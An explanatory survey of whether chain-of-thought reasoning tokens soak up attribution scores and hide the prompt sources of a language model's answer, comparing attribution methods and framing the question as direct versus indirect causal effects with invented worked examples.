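# Do chain-of-thought reasoning tokens absorb attribution and obscure the true input sources of a language model's answer?

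## What does it mean to attribute an answer to its inputs when the model reasons first?

People who rely on a language model's answer often want to know which parts of the prompt led to it. Attribution methods address this by scoring pieces of the preceding text according to how much each contributed to a chosen output. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used attribution to help check whether a model's statements were accurate and to find passages that an attacker had planted in the prompt to control the reply. Attribution is harder for the many recent models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the method has to divide credit for the answer between the prompt and the reasoning.

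### How the reasoning becomes an input

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process on the longer text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, write step *i* as

$$y_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_n,\; y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

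where the *x*'s are the tokens of the prompt and the *y*'s are those that the model has already produced. Both kinds stand on the same side of the bar, as conditions for what comes next. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe reasoning tokens as "the sole persistent information carrier" between one step and the next. In practice, software also stores intermediate vectors for the text so far, known as keys and values. But these vectors depend only on the tokens, as Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, point out, so the store saves computation without adding information.

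A transcript from a reasoning model has three parts: the prompt, the reasoning trace (or chain of thought) and the answer. The prompt is everything before the trace, including any documents and, in the notation of *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), the earlier conversation. Special tokens mark where the trace begins and ends. These tokens differ between models, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) lists one pair for gpt-oss-20b and another for Qwen3-14B. Researchers can therefore split a transcript automatically, and if the end token is missing, they can tell that the trace broke off early.

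The model produces the reasoning trace as output, then uses it as input when writing the answer. Whether the trace can receive credit therefore depends on where the researcher starts the target, the text being attributed. If the target is everything the model wrote, only the prompt precedes it, so only the prompt can receive credit. If the target is the answer alone, the trace can receive credit too. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang et al.) treats earlier output as input in its formula for attributing a selected statement, which measures the statement's probability given the context, the query and the response so far.

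### An example: three variables in a long prompt

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well models use long prompts, introduced a task that gives a simple example of the difficulty. In a slightly adapted version, a long prompt contains the statements "X1 = 4821", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2", scattered among filler such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The prompt ends with a request for the value of X3 (the original task is to find every variable that holds a given value). The model writes in its trace that X1 is 4821, that X2 equals X1 and so is 4821, and that X3 equals X2 and so is also 4821. It then answers 4821.

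The number is arbitrary, so the model cannot have learned the answer in training. Experimenters also know exactly which statements matter. For this reason, *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the task to test attribution methods, and counts every assignment in the chain as correct evidence.

The digits appear in the prompt only in "X1 = 4821", but the question can't be answered without the other two assignments, which connect those digits to X3. However, the last line of the trace already gives the value of X3, so the model needs only to copy it. Someone checking the answer against its source will want it attributed to the three assignments, while someone studying the model's final step may well want it attributed to the line in the trace.

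### The main families of method

An attribution method takes a model, a text divided into pieces (tokens, sentences or whole documents) and a target output, and gives each piece a numerical score. The score is meant to reflect how much the piece caused the output, which is different from how well it supports the output. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer as a result, the sentence caused the answer without supporting it, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues want a method to identify that sentence.

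The most direct approach is to remove a piece and see what happens. In the leave-one-out version, the score of piece *s* is the drop in the log-probability of the target *Y* when *s* is missing from the text *X*:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \setminus s)$$

Leave-one-out requires one run of the model for each piece, plus one for the full text. Liu and colleagues cut this computation by a factor of more than 300 in some settings by reusing stored vectors, testing paragraphs before sentences and using a smaller model in place of the large one. Leave-one-out can miss duplicated information, because if two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may change little. It also leaves the rest of the text unchanged. *Thought Anchors* (2025) includes a test that instead replaces a sentence of the trace with one that has a different meaning, has the model generate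 the rest again and compares the final answers over 100 continuations.

Gradient methods avoid removal. They ask how fast the target's probability changes as the numbers that represent a token change slightly, and they may take the size of that gradient as the token's score. A gradient can be zero for an input that matters, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*). It rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays flat from there, so at *x* = 2 the gradient gives the input no credit for the rise. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline *x*′ to the actual input:

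$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the difference in output between the input and the baseline. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros. The method is slow on long outputs. Pan and colleagues say it takes over 10 hours to explain a single generation of 5,000 tokens.

Attention weights are much cheaper, since the model computes them anyway. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer contains several attention heads. A head mixes information from earlier positions into the current one, in proportions that sum to 1. The simplest score for a piece averages those proportions over all *L* layers, *H* heads and target tokens:

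$$\text{score}(s) = \frac{1}{LH\,|Y|}\sum_{\ell,h}\sum_{j \in Y}\sum_{i \in s} a^{\ell h}_{j,i}$$

where *a* is the weight on token *i* when the model produces token *j*. Attention rollout, from 2020, instead multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, to follow information further down. Both ignore what the heads actually carry and everything that happens outside attention. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaged attention worked well for some models and badly for others.

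Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, starts with the output score and hands it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit passes its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended the method to attention. For a linear layer with inputs *x*, weights *W* and outputs *z*, the rule is

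$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where *R* is relevance and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. In principle the total stays constant from layer to layer. In transformers it does so only roughly, partly because existing versions overlook the encoding of token positions, according to *Revisiting LRP*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference.

The families can disagree even on a very small problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as an example. AttnLRP's rule for multiplication splits relevance equally between two factors. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, then 2, 3 and 4 receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.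 In the paper's experiments with BERT, a small language model from 2018, an older variant of relevance propagation tracked leave-one-out better than AttnLRP did. BERT is far from a modern reasoning model, but the arithmetic in the example does not depend on model size.

Information flow routes, from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also work backwards from the prediction. Every vector in a transformer is a sum of incoming vectors, and the method asks how close each incoming vector *z* comes to the sum *y*:

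$$\text{proximity}(z,y) = \max\left(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\right)$$

The bars stand for the sum of absolute values. Dividing each proximity by the total gives the importance. For example, if *y* = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the proximities are 3 and 1 and the importances are 75% and 25%. The calculation needs only one run of the model. Pan and colleagues, whose method uses the same measure, caution that it captures how much of a token's representation reaches the target, and that whether the token had a causal effect must be tested separately by removing it.

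The last family learns to predict the results of removals. *ContextCite* deletes random subsets of the sentences, records the probability *p* of the original response each time, and fits a linear model:

$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight *w*ᵢ becomes its score. The fit favours solutions in which most weights are zero, so a few dozen deletions can suffice; Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a case with 98 sentences and 32 deletions. Each new response needs a new fit, though. AT2, the method of *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learns one coefficient *θ* for each attention head and reuses it on later texts:

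$$w_i = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\text{Attn}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where Attn is the attention that a head pays to the piece, averaged over the target. Training costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new text takes less time than a single run.

All but two of these methods date from before 2025, and their developers tested them mainly on images, short predictions, summaries and direct answers. The two newer methods, AT2 and the sentence-swapping test in *Thought Anchors*, can handle reasoning traces. The sentence-swapping test scores the steps of a trace by their effect on the final answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues included a reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in their tests of AT2 and counted its trace among the pieces to score, a task they call "thought attribution".

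### Attribution mass and normalisation

Raw scores come in different units, so researchers often convert them to shares. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total:

$$a_i = \frac{\max(s_i,0)}{\sum_j \max(s_j,0)}$$

Attribution mass is the total attribution shared among the pieces, here equal to 1. The mass on the trace is the sum of *a* over its tokens, so a larger share for the trace leaves less for the prompt. Absorption is the concentration of mass on the trace, and Pan and colleagues found that the trace receives most of the total. If an answer has several tokens, they score each one separately and average the results.

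A statement's share of the attribution depends on which pieces are included in the total. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "X1 = 4821" has a raw score of 0.6, the rest of the prompt 0.4 and the trace 3. The statement's share is 15%, but it becomes 60% if the researcher drops the trace before dividing. Pan and colleagues drop the trace when they compare how well older methods rank parts of the prompt. This doesn't affect the ranking, but anyone who sees only the shares calculated without the trace cannot tell that absorption took place. A 15% share also means different things under different methods. Integrated gradients divide up a difference in output, while leave-one-out scores need not add up to any particular quantity. In the multiplication example, they total 72 for an output of 24.

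### Two meanings of "faithful"

Papers in this field use "faithful" for two properties. One, attribution faithfulness, is how well the scores predict the effect of removing or altering text. A common test deletes the *k* highest-scoring pieces and measures the fall in the log-probability of the target; a larger fall means a better method. Another test deletes random subsets and checks whether the summed scores of each subset rank the effects correctly. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, mean this property when they call their attributions "more faithful to the model's behavior" than those of rival methods.

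Trace faithfulness is how well the reasoning text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Levy and colleagues use this sense when they argue that reasoning tokens are not a faithful explanation of what the model does. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses both senses, applying the term to attributions and to the explanations that models provide. Both properties are matters of degree, and in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to grade faithfulness instead of treating it as all or nothing.

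We can't infer one property from a result about the other. In the variable chain, a method might give its highest score to the trace's last line, and deleting that line might make 4821 much less likely. The attribution would then be faithful, but the model could still have computed the value of X3 internally before writing the trace. In that case, the written steps would not be the ones that first produced the number.

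## How much attribution do reasoning tokens take from the prompt?

Pan and colleagues measured absorption most directly, in a pilot study to motivate FlashTrace, their method for tracing attribution back through the reasoning. They gave Qwen-3 8B, an open-weight model, a variable-tracking problem from RULER like the one with X1, X2 and X3. They told the model to answer immediately in one run and encouraged it to reason step by step first in the other. It answered correctly both times. They then used AttnLRP to attribute the final answer's tokens to all the text before them.

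Pan and colleagues report that the share of attribution on reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. Their chart shows 19% and 7%, which appear to be the prompt's shares. If so, the prompt lost nearly two-thirds of the attribution it had received without reasoning.

### Recovery of the relevant inputs

Pan and colleagues also checked whether AttnLRP still picked out the right parts of the prompt. The recovery rate, their measure of this, is

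$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{|S_{\text{top}} \cap S_{\text{gt}}|}{|S_{\text{gt}}|}$$

where *S*_gt is the set of tokens in the assignments that the answer depends on, and *S*_top is the 10% of prompt tokens with the highest scores. Recovery was 26% when the model answered directly and 9% when it reasoned first.

This ranking includes only prompt tokens. If the trace had taken the same proportion of every prompt token's score, neither their order nor the recovery rate would have changed. The recovery rate fell, so AttnLRP also ordered the prompt tokens less well, possibly because once the trace contains "X3 = 4821", the answer depends less directly on the assignments than on the wording of the question. The pilot did not test this explanation.

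On average, a random ranking would put 10% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth, so AttnLRP did no better than chance with reasoning. It did not do well without reasoning either, leaving about three-quarters of the relevant tokens outside the top tenth.

However, the pilot used only one example. Suppose, for illustration, that the relevant assignments took up 40 of the prompt's tokens. Recovery of 26% would then be about 10 tokens, and 9% would be about 4. A single assignment could account for most of the difference, because its tokens may well rise or fall in the ranking together.

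In their later benchmark, Pan and colleagues used 100 examples for each version of the task. With a trace present, AttnLRP recovered 17% to 23% of the relevant tokens, about twice the pilot's figure and clearly better than chance. The benchmark had no direct answers for comparison, so it can't confirm the size of the fall.

It is also unclear which method produced the recovery figures. Pan and colleagues name AttnLRP in the main text, but in an appendix they write that the "baseline" in the recovery chart was a perturbation method, which scores tokens by altering the input. That label seems to belong to a neighbouring chart of running times, so the appendix may refer to the wrong chart.

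### What received 80% when there was no reasoning?

A direct answer has no reasoning trace, so the 80% can't have gone to one. The appendix describes the two instructions given to the model but does not explain the 80%. It most likely went to earlier parts of the answer itself. If the model writes "The value of X3 is 4821", everything before the last digit is already part of the preceding text when the model generates that digit, and can receive attribution. The markers that separate the user's turn from the model's may also have received some.

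If this is right, the pilot compared generated text's share of attribution without a reasoning trace (about 81%) with its share when a trace was present (about 93%). Generated text already received most of the attribution without a trace, and adding one reduced the prompt's share by 12 percentage points. How the 93% divides between the trace and the earlier part of the answer is unknown.

Pan and colleagues also write that the trace's share grows in proportion to its length. Two runs on one problem cannot establish that, and a share above 90% has little room left to grow. Their evidence for absorption itself is broader. They also tested 100 examples from MoreHopQA, a set of questions that take three or more steps to answer, using FlashTrace's own scores instead of AttnLRP's. The prompt received most of the attribution only after three rounds of tracing back through the trace. Absorption therefore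 also occurs with a second attribution method and a second task, although the model was again Qwen-3 8B.

### Attention from the answer to the trace

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Suppressing the reasoning trace lowered the models' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by about 10 percentage points. They also measured attention from the answer tokens, averaged over all layers and heads for 100 problems per model. The largest share went to other answer tokens, a substantial share went to the trace, and relatively little went to the question. This ordering fits the explanation of the 80% given above, though attention weights and AttnLRP scores are different quantities.

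Length accounts for part of the trace's share. MATH-500 questions are short compared with their traces. A head that spread its attention evenly over 100 question tokens and 900 trace tokens would give 90% of its attention to the trace, whatever the trace contained. Zhang and colleagues found heads close to this pattern in the early layers.

In the middle layers they found a different kind of attention head, which they call reasoning-focus heads. As the model writes its answer, these heads attend unevenly to the trace, moving along it from the beginning and often ending near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model starts to check its solution or try another.

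These heads can also reveal sources that averaging over all heads hides. In one algebra problem, the smallest model left the constant −24 out of its answer because it had written "C is 0" in the trace. Attention from those words, averaged over all heads, went mostly to the text just before them. But one reasoning-focus head gave about five times as much weight as the average did to an earlier remark that the *r*³ term was zero. The model had apparently confused that term with the constant. The source of the mistake was in the trace, so a method that attributed the answer only to the prompt would have missed it.

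Another way to separate content from position is to shuffle the sentences of the trace and measure how much the attention changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports differences of 7 to 15 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 7 to 19 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0 to 6 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The paper treats 7 points or more as a sign that the model is processing the trace's content. This threshold is not firm, because it comes from a gap in the paper's own results, which used 50 examples per task.

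The same paper found that the trace received an average of 29% of the attention at the final answer token. This is far below the 90% or more in the pilot, but the two figures measure different things. Attention tends to collect on the first token of a text, whatever that token is, which leaves less for everything else. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in all three of their models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also describes Qwen3-8B as processing its reasoning even when that reasoning is "decorative", meaning the answer does not need it. High attention to the trace is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on it.

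Zhang and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the reasoning trace by using activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. They paired questions that differ in one detail, such as how many sides a pentagon has and how many a hexagon has. They edited the two outputs so that the closing phrases of the traces lined up, then copied the vector for the token that stated the result. This moved the model's output up to about halfway from one answer to the other. The effect faded in the middle layers, at about the depth where copying vectors from the last tokens of the answer began to change the output. This suggests that the middle layers carry the result from the trace to the answer.

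Unlike attention alone, the patching results provide causal evidence that the answer draws on the trace. But the patched token came from a phrase that already stated the conclusion, like the last line of the trace in the X3 example, so the experiment doesn't show how much the answer depends on the steps before it. The researchers also caution that their questions were artificial and that the results may not carry over to larger reasoning models.

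*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that smaller models that take both images and text attended to the image intermittently while reasoning, and that this attention rose sharply when they wrote the answer. Larger models divided their attention to the image more evenly between the two stages. A reasoning trace can repeat text exactly but can only describe an image, which may be why the answer draws on the image again. Models that attended to the image mainly while answering tended to do worse with chain-of-thought reasoning.

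### Removing parts of the prompt and the trace

Wei and colleagues measured influence by removing text. Their method, AttriCoT, splits the prompt into sentences or lines and the model's output into paragraphs. It applies leave-one-out to each piece and records the change in the average log-probability of every later paragraph. For each output paragraph *t*, it then fits a linear model:

$$\log p(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\,\mathbb{1}[x_s] + \sum_{\tau<t} \beta_{\tau,t}\,\mathbb{1}[y_\tau]$$

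The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if a piece is present and 0 if it is missing. The score of prompt piece *s* is *α*, and the score of an earlier output paragraph *τ* is *β*. A run with one piece missing shows how that piece affects everything after it, so the same set of runs works for every output paragraph.

Wei and colleagues applied AttriCoT to four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They tested each method's scores by deleting the pieces it ranked highest, and AttriCoT did better than a sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors* in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On grade-school mathematics problems, a version that needed less computation because it only switched off attention to each piece in one layer scored between a third and a half as high as AttriCoT. This is another reason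 to give removal experiments more weight than attention.

They summarise the prompt's importance in two ways. The input fraction divides the total score of the prompt by the total score of everything before paragraph *t*, while the input ratio does the same with averages per piece:

$$F(t) = \frac{\sum_s |\alpha_{s,t}|}{\sum_s |\alpha_{s,t}| + \sum_{\tau<t} |\beta_{\tau,t}|} \qquad\qquad R(t) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_s |\alpha_{s,t}|}{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{all prior}} |\text{score}|}$$

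The input fraction corresponds to the prompt's share of attribution mass. It generally starts high and declines as the output gets longer, which agrees with Pan and colleagues. It declines more slowly on the multiple-choice datasets, and Wei and colleagues suggest this is because the model has to keep using the answer options in the prompt.

The input ratio also starts high and declines at first, but then rises to a peak between about 50% and 80% of the way through the output. The peak comes later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues interpret the rise as the model returning to the prompt to check an answer it has reached, and they plan further work to confirm this. If they are right, the prompt has a second period of direct influence that attribution from the final answer alone would largely miss.

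Some of the rise in the input ratio may come from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose a prompt has five sentences, each with a score of 3, and every earlier output paragraph has a score of 1. After 10 paragraphs, the input fraction is 15/25, or 60%, and the input ratio is 1.8. After 50 paragraphs, the fraction has fallen to 23% and the ratio has risen to about 2.5, although no individual score has changed. The effect could be stronger in real traces, because Wei and colleagues found that a paragraph's influence drops quickly over the next few steps. A long trace therefore contains many distant paragraphs with low scores, which lower the average that the prompt is compared with. The calculation can't be the whole explanation, since it would not make the ratio fall after its peak. The horizontal scale also covers the whole output, including the final answer, which can be long, so a peak at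 80% may lie in the answer on some problems.

Leave-one-out also handles duplicated information poorly, and traces often repeat the prompt. Once the trace contains "X1 = 4821", the original statement in the prompt may get a low score for its effect on later paragraphs, even though the trace could not have contained the number without it.

### Attribution that stops at the trace

Researchers sometimes want to attribute the response to the reasoning trace. Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed thought attribution because the response often condenses the trace, so the trace is the place to look for how the model reached a conclusion. AT2 scores the text in a single pass and does not identify where the important parts of the trace came from.

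They tested AT2 on DROP, which asks questions about a paragraph of text, and on Global Opinions QA, which asks for views on world issues. For DROP, they scored both the paragraph and the trace. They report how well the scores predict the effects of removing text, but not how the total attribution divides between the paragraph and the trace, so their results don't give another estimate of absorption. For the opinion questions, only the trace could receive credit, so its share is 100% by construction.

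One of those questions asks how important it is for a country's future that Copts and other religious minorities can practise their religion freely. The model replied that it was very important because religious freedom promotes social harmony, economic diversity and political stability. AT2 gave high scores to a sentence near the end of the trace that lists the same three benefits. Tracing that sentence back to the prompt would explain why the model discussed religious freedom, but not where the three benefits came from, because the question does not mention them.

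## Is absorption an error, or a correct answer to a different question?

Pan and colleagues call absorption both "structurally expected" and "problematic". They expect it because each token a model writes depends directly on the tokens just before it. They consider it a problem because someone who wants to know what determined a proof is usually looking for the original problem statement, but the method points to the previous line of the derivation. Both judgements can be right, because the prompt affects the answer directly, when the model reads it while writing the answer, and indirectly, through the reasoning the model writes first.

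### Direct, indirect and total effects

```
prompt ─────► reasoning trace ─────► answer
   │                                   ▲
   └───────────────────────────────────┘
```

The reasoning trace is a mediator, meaning something through which a cause acts on an outcome. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses the same diagram to study hints placed in prompts, with definitions from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first presented in 2001). One of Pearl's examples is a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which make clots more likely. The pill's total effect on clots could therefore be close to zero even if its direct effect were harmful.

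Let *P*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of a particular answer when the prompt is *x* and the trace is *c*. Suppose the model writes trace *c* when given prompt *x*, and trace *c*′ when given prompt *x*′. The effects of changing the prompt from *x* to *x*′ are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= P(x',c') - P(x,c)\\
\text{natural direct effect} &= P(x',c) - P(x,c)\\
\text{natural indirect effect} &= P(x,c') - P(x,c)
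\end{aligned}$$

"Natural" means that the model would write these traces by itself for one prompt or the other. Because a model samples its traces, each term is, strictly speaking, an average over many of them.

In medicine these quantities are hard to measure. Suppose a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them. The drug's natural direct effect depends on how each treated patient would have fared with the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. Pearl notes that measuring this would require testing the same people both with and without the drug. This problem doesn't arise with language models, because a researcher can run a model on any prompt with any reasoning trace.

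### Four probabilities for one answer

In the variable-chain task, let prompt *x* contain "X1 = 1177" and let *x*′ contain "X1 = 4821", with everything else the same. Trace *c* concludes that X3 is 1177, and trace *c*′ concludes that it is 4821. Here are some invented probabilities that the model answers 4821:

| | Trace *c* (1177) | Trace *c*′ (4821) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt *x* (1177) | 0.01 | 0.90 |
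| Prompt *x*′ (4821) | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The total effect of changing the prompt is 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97. The direct effect is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, and the indirect effect is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. These add up to 0.92. The other 0.05 is interaction, because the new prompt raises the probability by 0.03 when the trace contradicts it and by 0.08 when the trace agrees with it.

Pearl proved that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but that in general the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the indirect effect is 0.89, and changing *x*′ back to *x* while keeping *c*′ changes the probability by −0.08, so the total is 0.89 − (−0.08) = 0.97.

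Flat attribution, which runs once from the answer over all the earlier text, is close to this reverse change. The recorded transcript contains *x*′ and *c*′, and a removal method changes the prompt, keeps *c*′ fixed and measures the answer again. Replacing 4821 with 1177 in the prompt would give an effect of 0.08. The earlier figure of 0.03 came from holding a different trace fixed, but both are direct effects and far below the total effect of 0.97. On the logarithmic scale that leave-one-out uses, the prompt would score 0.085, compared with 4.6 for its total effect.

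The same test on the trace, replacing *c*′ with *c*, gives 0.98 − 0.04 = 0.94. The prompt's share is therefore 8% and the trace's is 92%. This looks very much like absorption, but the calculation is correct. The score for "X1 = 4821" is low because changing the statement would do little as long as the trace stayed in place. Anyone who concluded from the score that the statement hardly mattered would underestimate its effect by a factor of 12.

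Removal methods measure direct effects by construction. Walker and Ewetz define the score from any single-token method as a direct effect, and Pan and colleagues also conclude that standard attribution captures "direct, local causal effects". But attention weights and relevance propagation do not measure what happens when the text changes, and they may get even the direct effect wrong, as the disagreement over 2 × 3 × 4 suggests. A small share for the prompt is therefore a correct answer to the narrower question about direct effects only if the method also does well when researchers alter the prompt and keep the trace.

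The recovery rate in the FlashTrace pilot counts the variable assignments as the right answer, which makes sense for measuring the total effect. But if the wording of the question has a larger direct effect than the assignments, a perfect measure of direct effects could also have a low recovery rate. The fall from 26% to 9% therefore does not by itself show that AttnLRP's attributions were wrong.

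### Fixed and regenerated traces

To measure the total effect, researchers change the prompt and let the model write a new trace. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) do this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, comparing how often a model reaches a given answer with and without an attribute such as a patient's sex. Traces vary from run to run, so the comparison needs many samples. It measures the model's overall behaviour on a prompt, and Bürger and colleagues point out that it can't show whether the attribute influenced a particular response or whether the model would have given the same answer anyway. Flat attribution at least analyses the reply the user received.

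Another option is to keep the recorded trace but include it in the target. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, take the whole response, reasoning and answer together, and measure how much its log-probability falls when they mask chosen prompt tokens. If *x*° is the masked prompt and *a* the answer, the fall has two parts:

$$\Delta F = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(c'\mid x')}{p(c'\mid x^\circ)}}_{\text{trace}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(a\mid x',c')}{p(a\mid x^\circ,c')}}_{\text{answer}}$$

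The answer part is a direct effect like the one above. The trace part measures the prompt's effect on the reasoning. In the variable chain, the trace part would be large, because a model is very unlikely to write "X1 is 4821" without that statement in its input.

But the trace part covers everything in the trace, including text that doesn't affect the answer. If the prompt also told the model to reason in French, masking that instruction would make every word of a French trace less likely, and the instruction could outscore the assignments even though X3 is 4821 in any language. Walker and Ewetz make the related criticism that adding up the scores for each generated token treats all the tokens as equally important.

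Tests of attribution methods often keep the trace fixed as well. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove highly ranked pieces of an image or prompt and measure how probable the original response remains. This shows whether the pieces support the recorded text, but not whether the model would have reached a different answer without them.

### Gradients and sampled tokens

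Gradient methods are tied to the recorded trace for another reason. When a model draws the token "4821", it looks up that token's vector at the next step. A slight change to the prompt alters the probability of drawing "4821" but not the token's vector. A gradient calculated from the answer therefore treats the words of the trace as constants.

The missing part has a formula. Averaged over all the traces that the model might write, the gradient of the answer's probability is

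$$\nabla_x \sum_c p(c\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,c) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[\nabla_x\, p(a\mid x,c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[p(a\mid x,c)\,\nabla_x \log p(c\mid x)\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over traces drawn for prompt *x*. An ordinary gradient method computes the quantity inside the left-hand average, for one trace. The right-hand average is the effect of the prompt on which trace the model writes, and estimating it reliably can take a great many samples. Making the model always choose its most likely token does not help. A small enough change to the prompt then leaves every choice as it was, so the gradient through the choice is zero, until at some point the model switches abruptly to another token.

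DeltaTrace addresses a different weakness of gradients. Like integrated gradients, it avoids relying on the slope at a single point. Liang and colleagues run the model on the original and the masked prompt, and use the slope between the two runs:

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0} \quad\text{in place of}\quad f'(a_1)$$

Here *a* is the input to one operation inside the network, *h* = *f*(*a*) is its output, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the original and masked runs. The scores add up exactly to the measured fall in log-probability, and they can be negative for words that made the response less likely. But both runs contain the same response tokens, so the scores can't reflect what the model would have written instead.

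### When the prompt and the trace contain the same fact

Leave-one-out handles duplicated information poorly, so it may give a score of zero to both copies of "X1 = 4821", the one in the prompt and the one in the trace. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) illustrates the problem with a function that outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1. When both are 1, removing either one does not change the output.

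Leo Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, encountered this problem with larger models. If a model in effect takes a vote among several copies of a number, changing one copy barely affects the output, even though the model is using all of them. In a separate experiment, Gao changed one number by at most 3 in GPT-4's reasoning on school mathematics problems and had the model continue from there. GPT-4 still solved 68% of the problems it had originally solved. It may have used another copy of the number, but Gao also suggests that it may have corrected the change as if it were a typo.

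Gao's remedy was the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. It averages what a piece adds over every order in which the pieces could arrive. For two pieces, the score of piece 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

where *v* is the probability of the answer when only the listed pieces are present. If either copy is enough on its own, each receives a half, and three copies that vote receive a third each. The number of combinations doubles with every extra piece, so Gao scored only the numbers in the text, replacing the absent ones with underscores. A sampling method could reduce the cost, but underscores are unusual input and may make the model behave differently.

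One commenter on the post objected that Shapley values let the pieces arrive in any order, whereas order matters in a language model. The objection applies to absorption because Shapley values share credit fairly between copies of a fact without accounting for one copy having produced the other. If we apply the formula to the four probabilities above and treat the prompt and the trace as independent pieces, the prompt receives 0.055 and the trace 0.915. The scores now add up to the total effect of 0.97, but the prompt still gets less than 6% of it.

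In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) showed that the usual form of Shapley values "can only represent direct effects". In their alternative, changing an input also changes whatever that input causes. Setting the prompt to *x*′ would therefore also produce trace *c*′, and the prompt's score would rise to 0.525. A stricter version, which they discuss but did not originate, always counts causes before their consequences and would give the prompt all of the attribution.

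| Calculation, using the invented probabilities | Prompt | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Change one and keep the other as recorded | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Shapley values, with prompt and trace independent | 0.055 | 0.915 |
| Causal Shapley values, averaged over both orders | 0.525 | 0.445 |
| Causal Shapley values, with the prompt always first | 0.97 | 0 |

### Fixed words and fixed hidden states

Holding the trace fixed can mean keeping its words or keeping its hidden states, the vectors that the model computes at each word. Each hidden state depends on all the tokens up to that point, including those in the prompt. If a researcher changes the prompt but keeps the trace's words, the model recomputes the hidden states, which can then carry information from the new prompt that the words do not show. Liang and colleagues state that this happens in their method. The "direct" effect measured with fixed words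 therefore includes influence that passes through the trace's hidden states.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied an extreme case by placing meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. With the filler, the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" In the layer where attention from the answer to the question had been strongest, that attention fell from 15.8% to 3–4%, while 13% to 18% went to the dots. The dots drew attention away from the question much as a reasoning trace does, although a reader could learn nothing from them.

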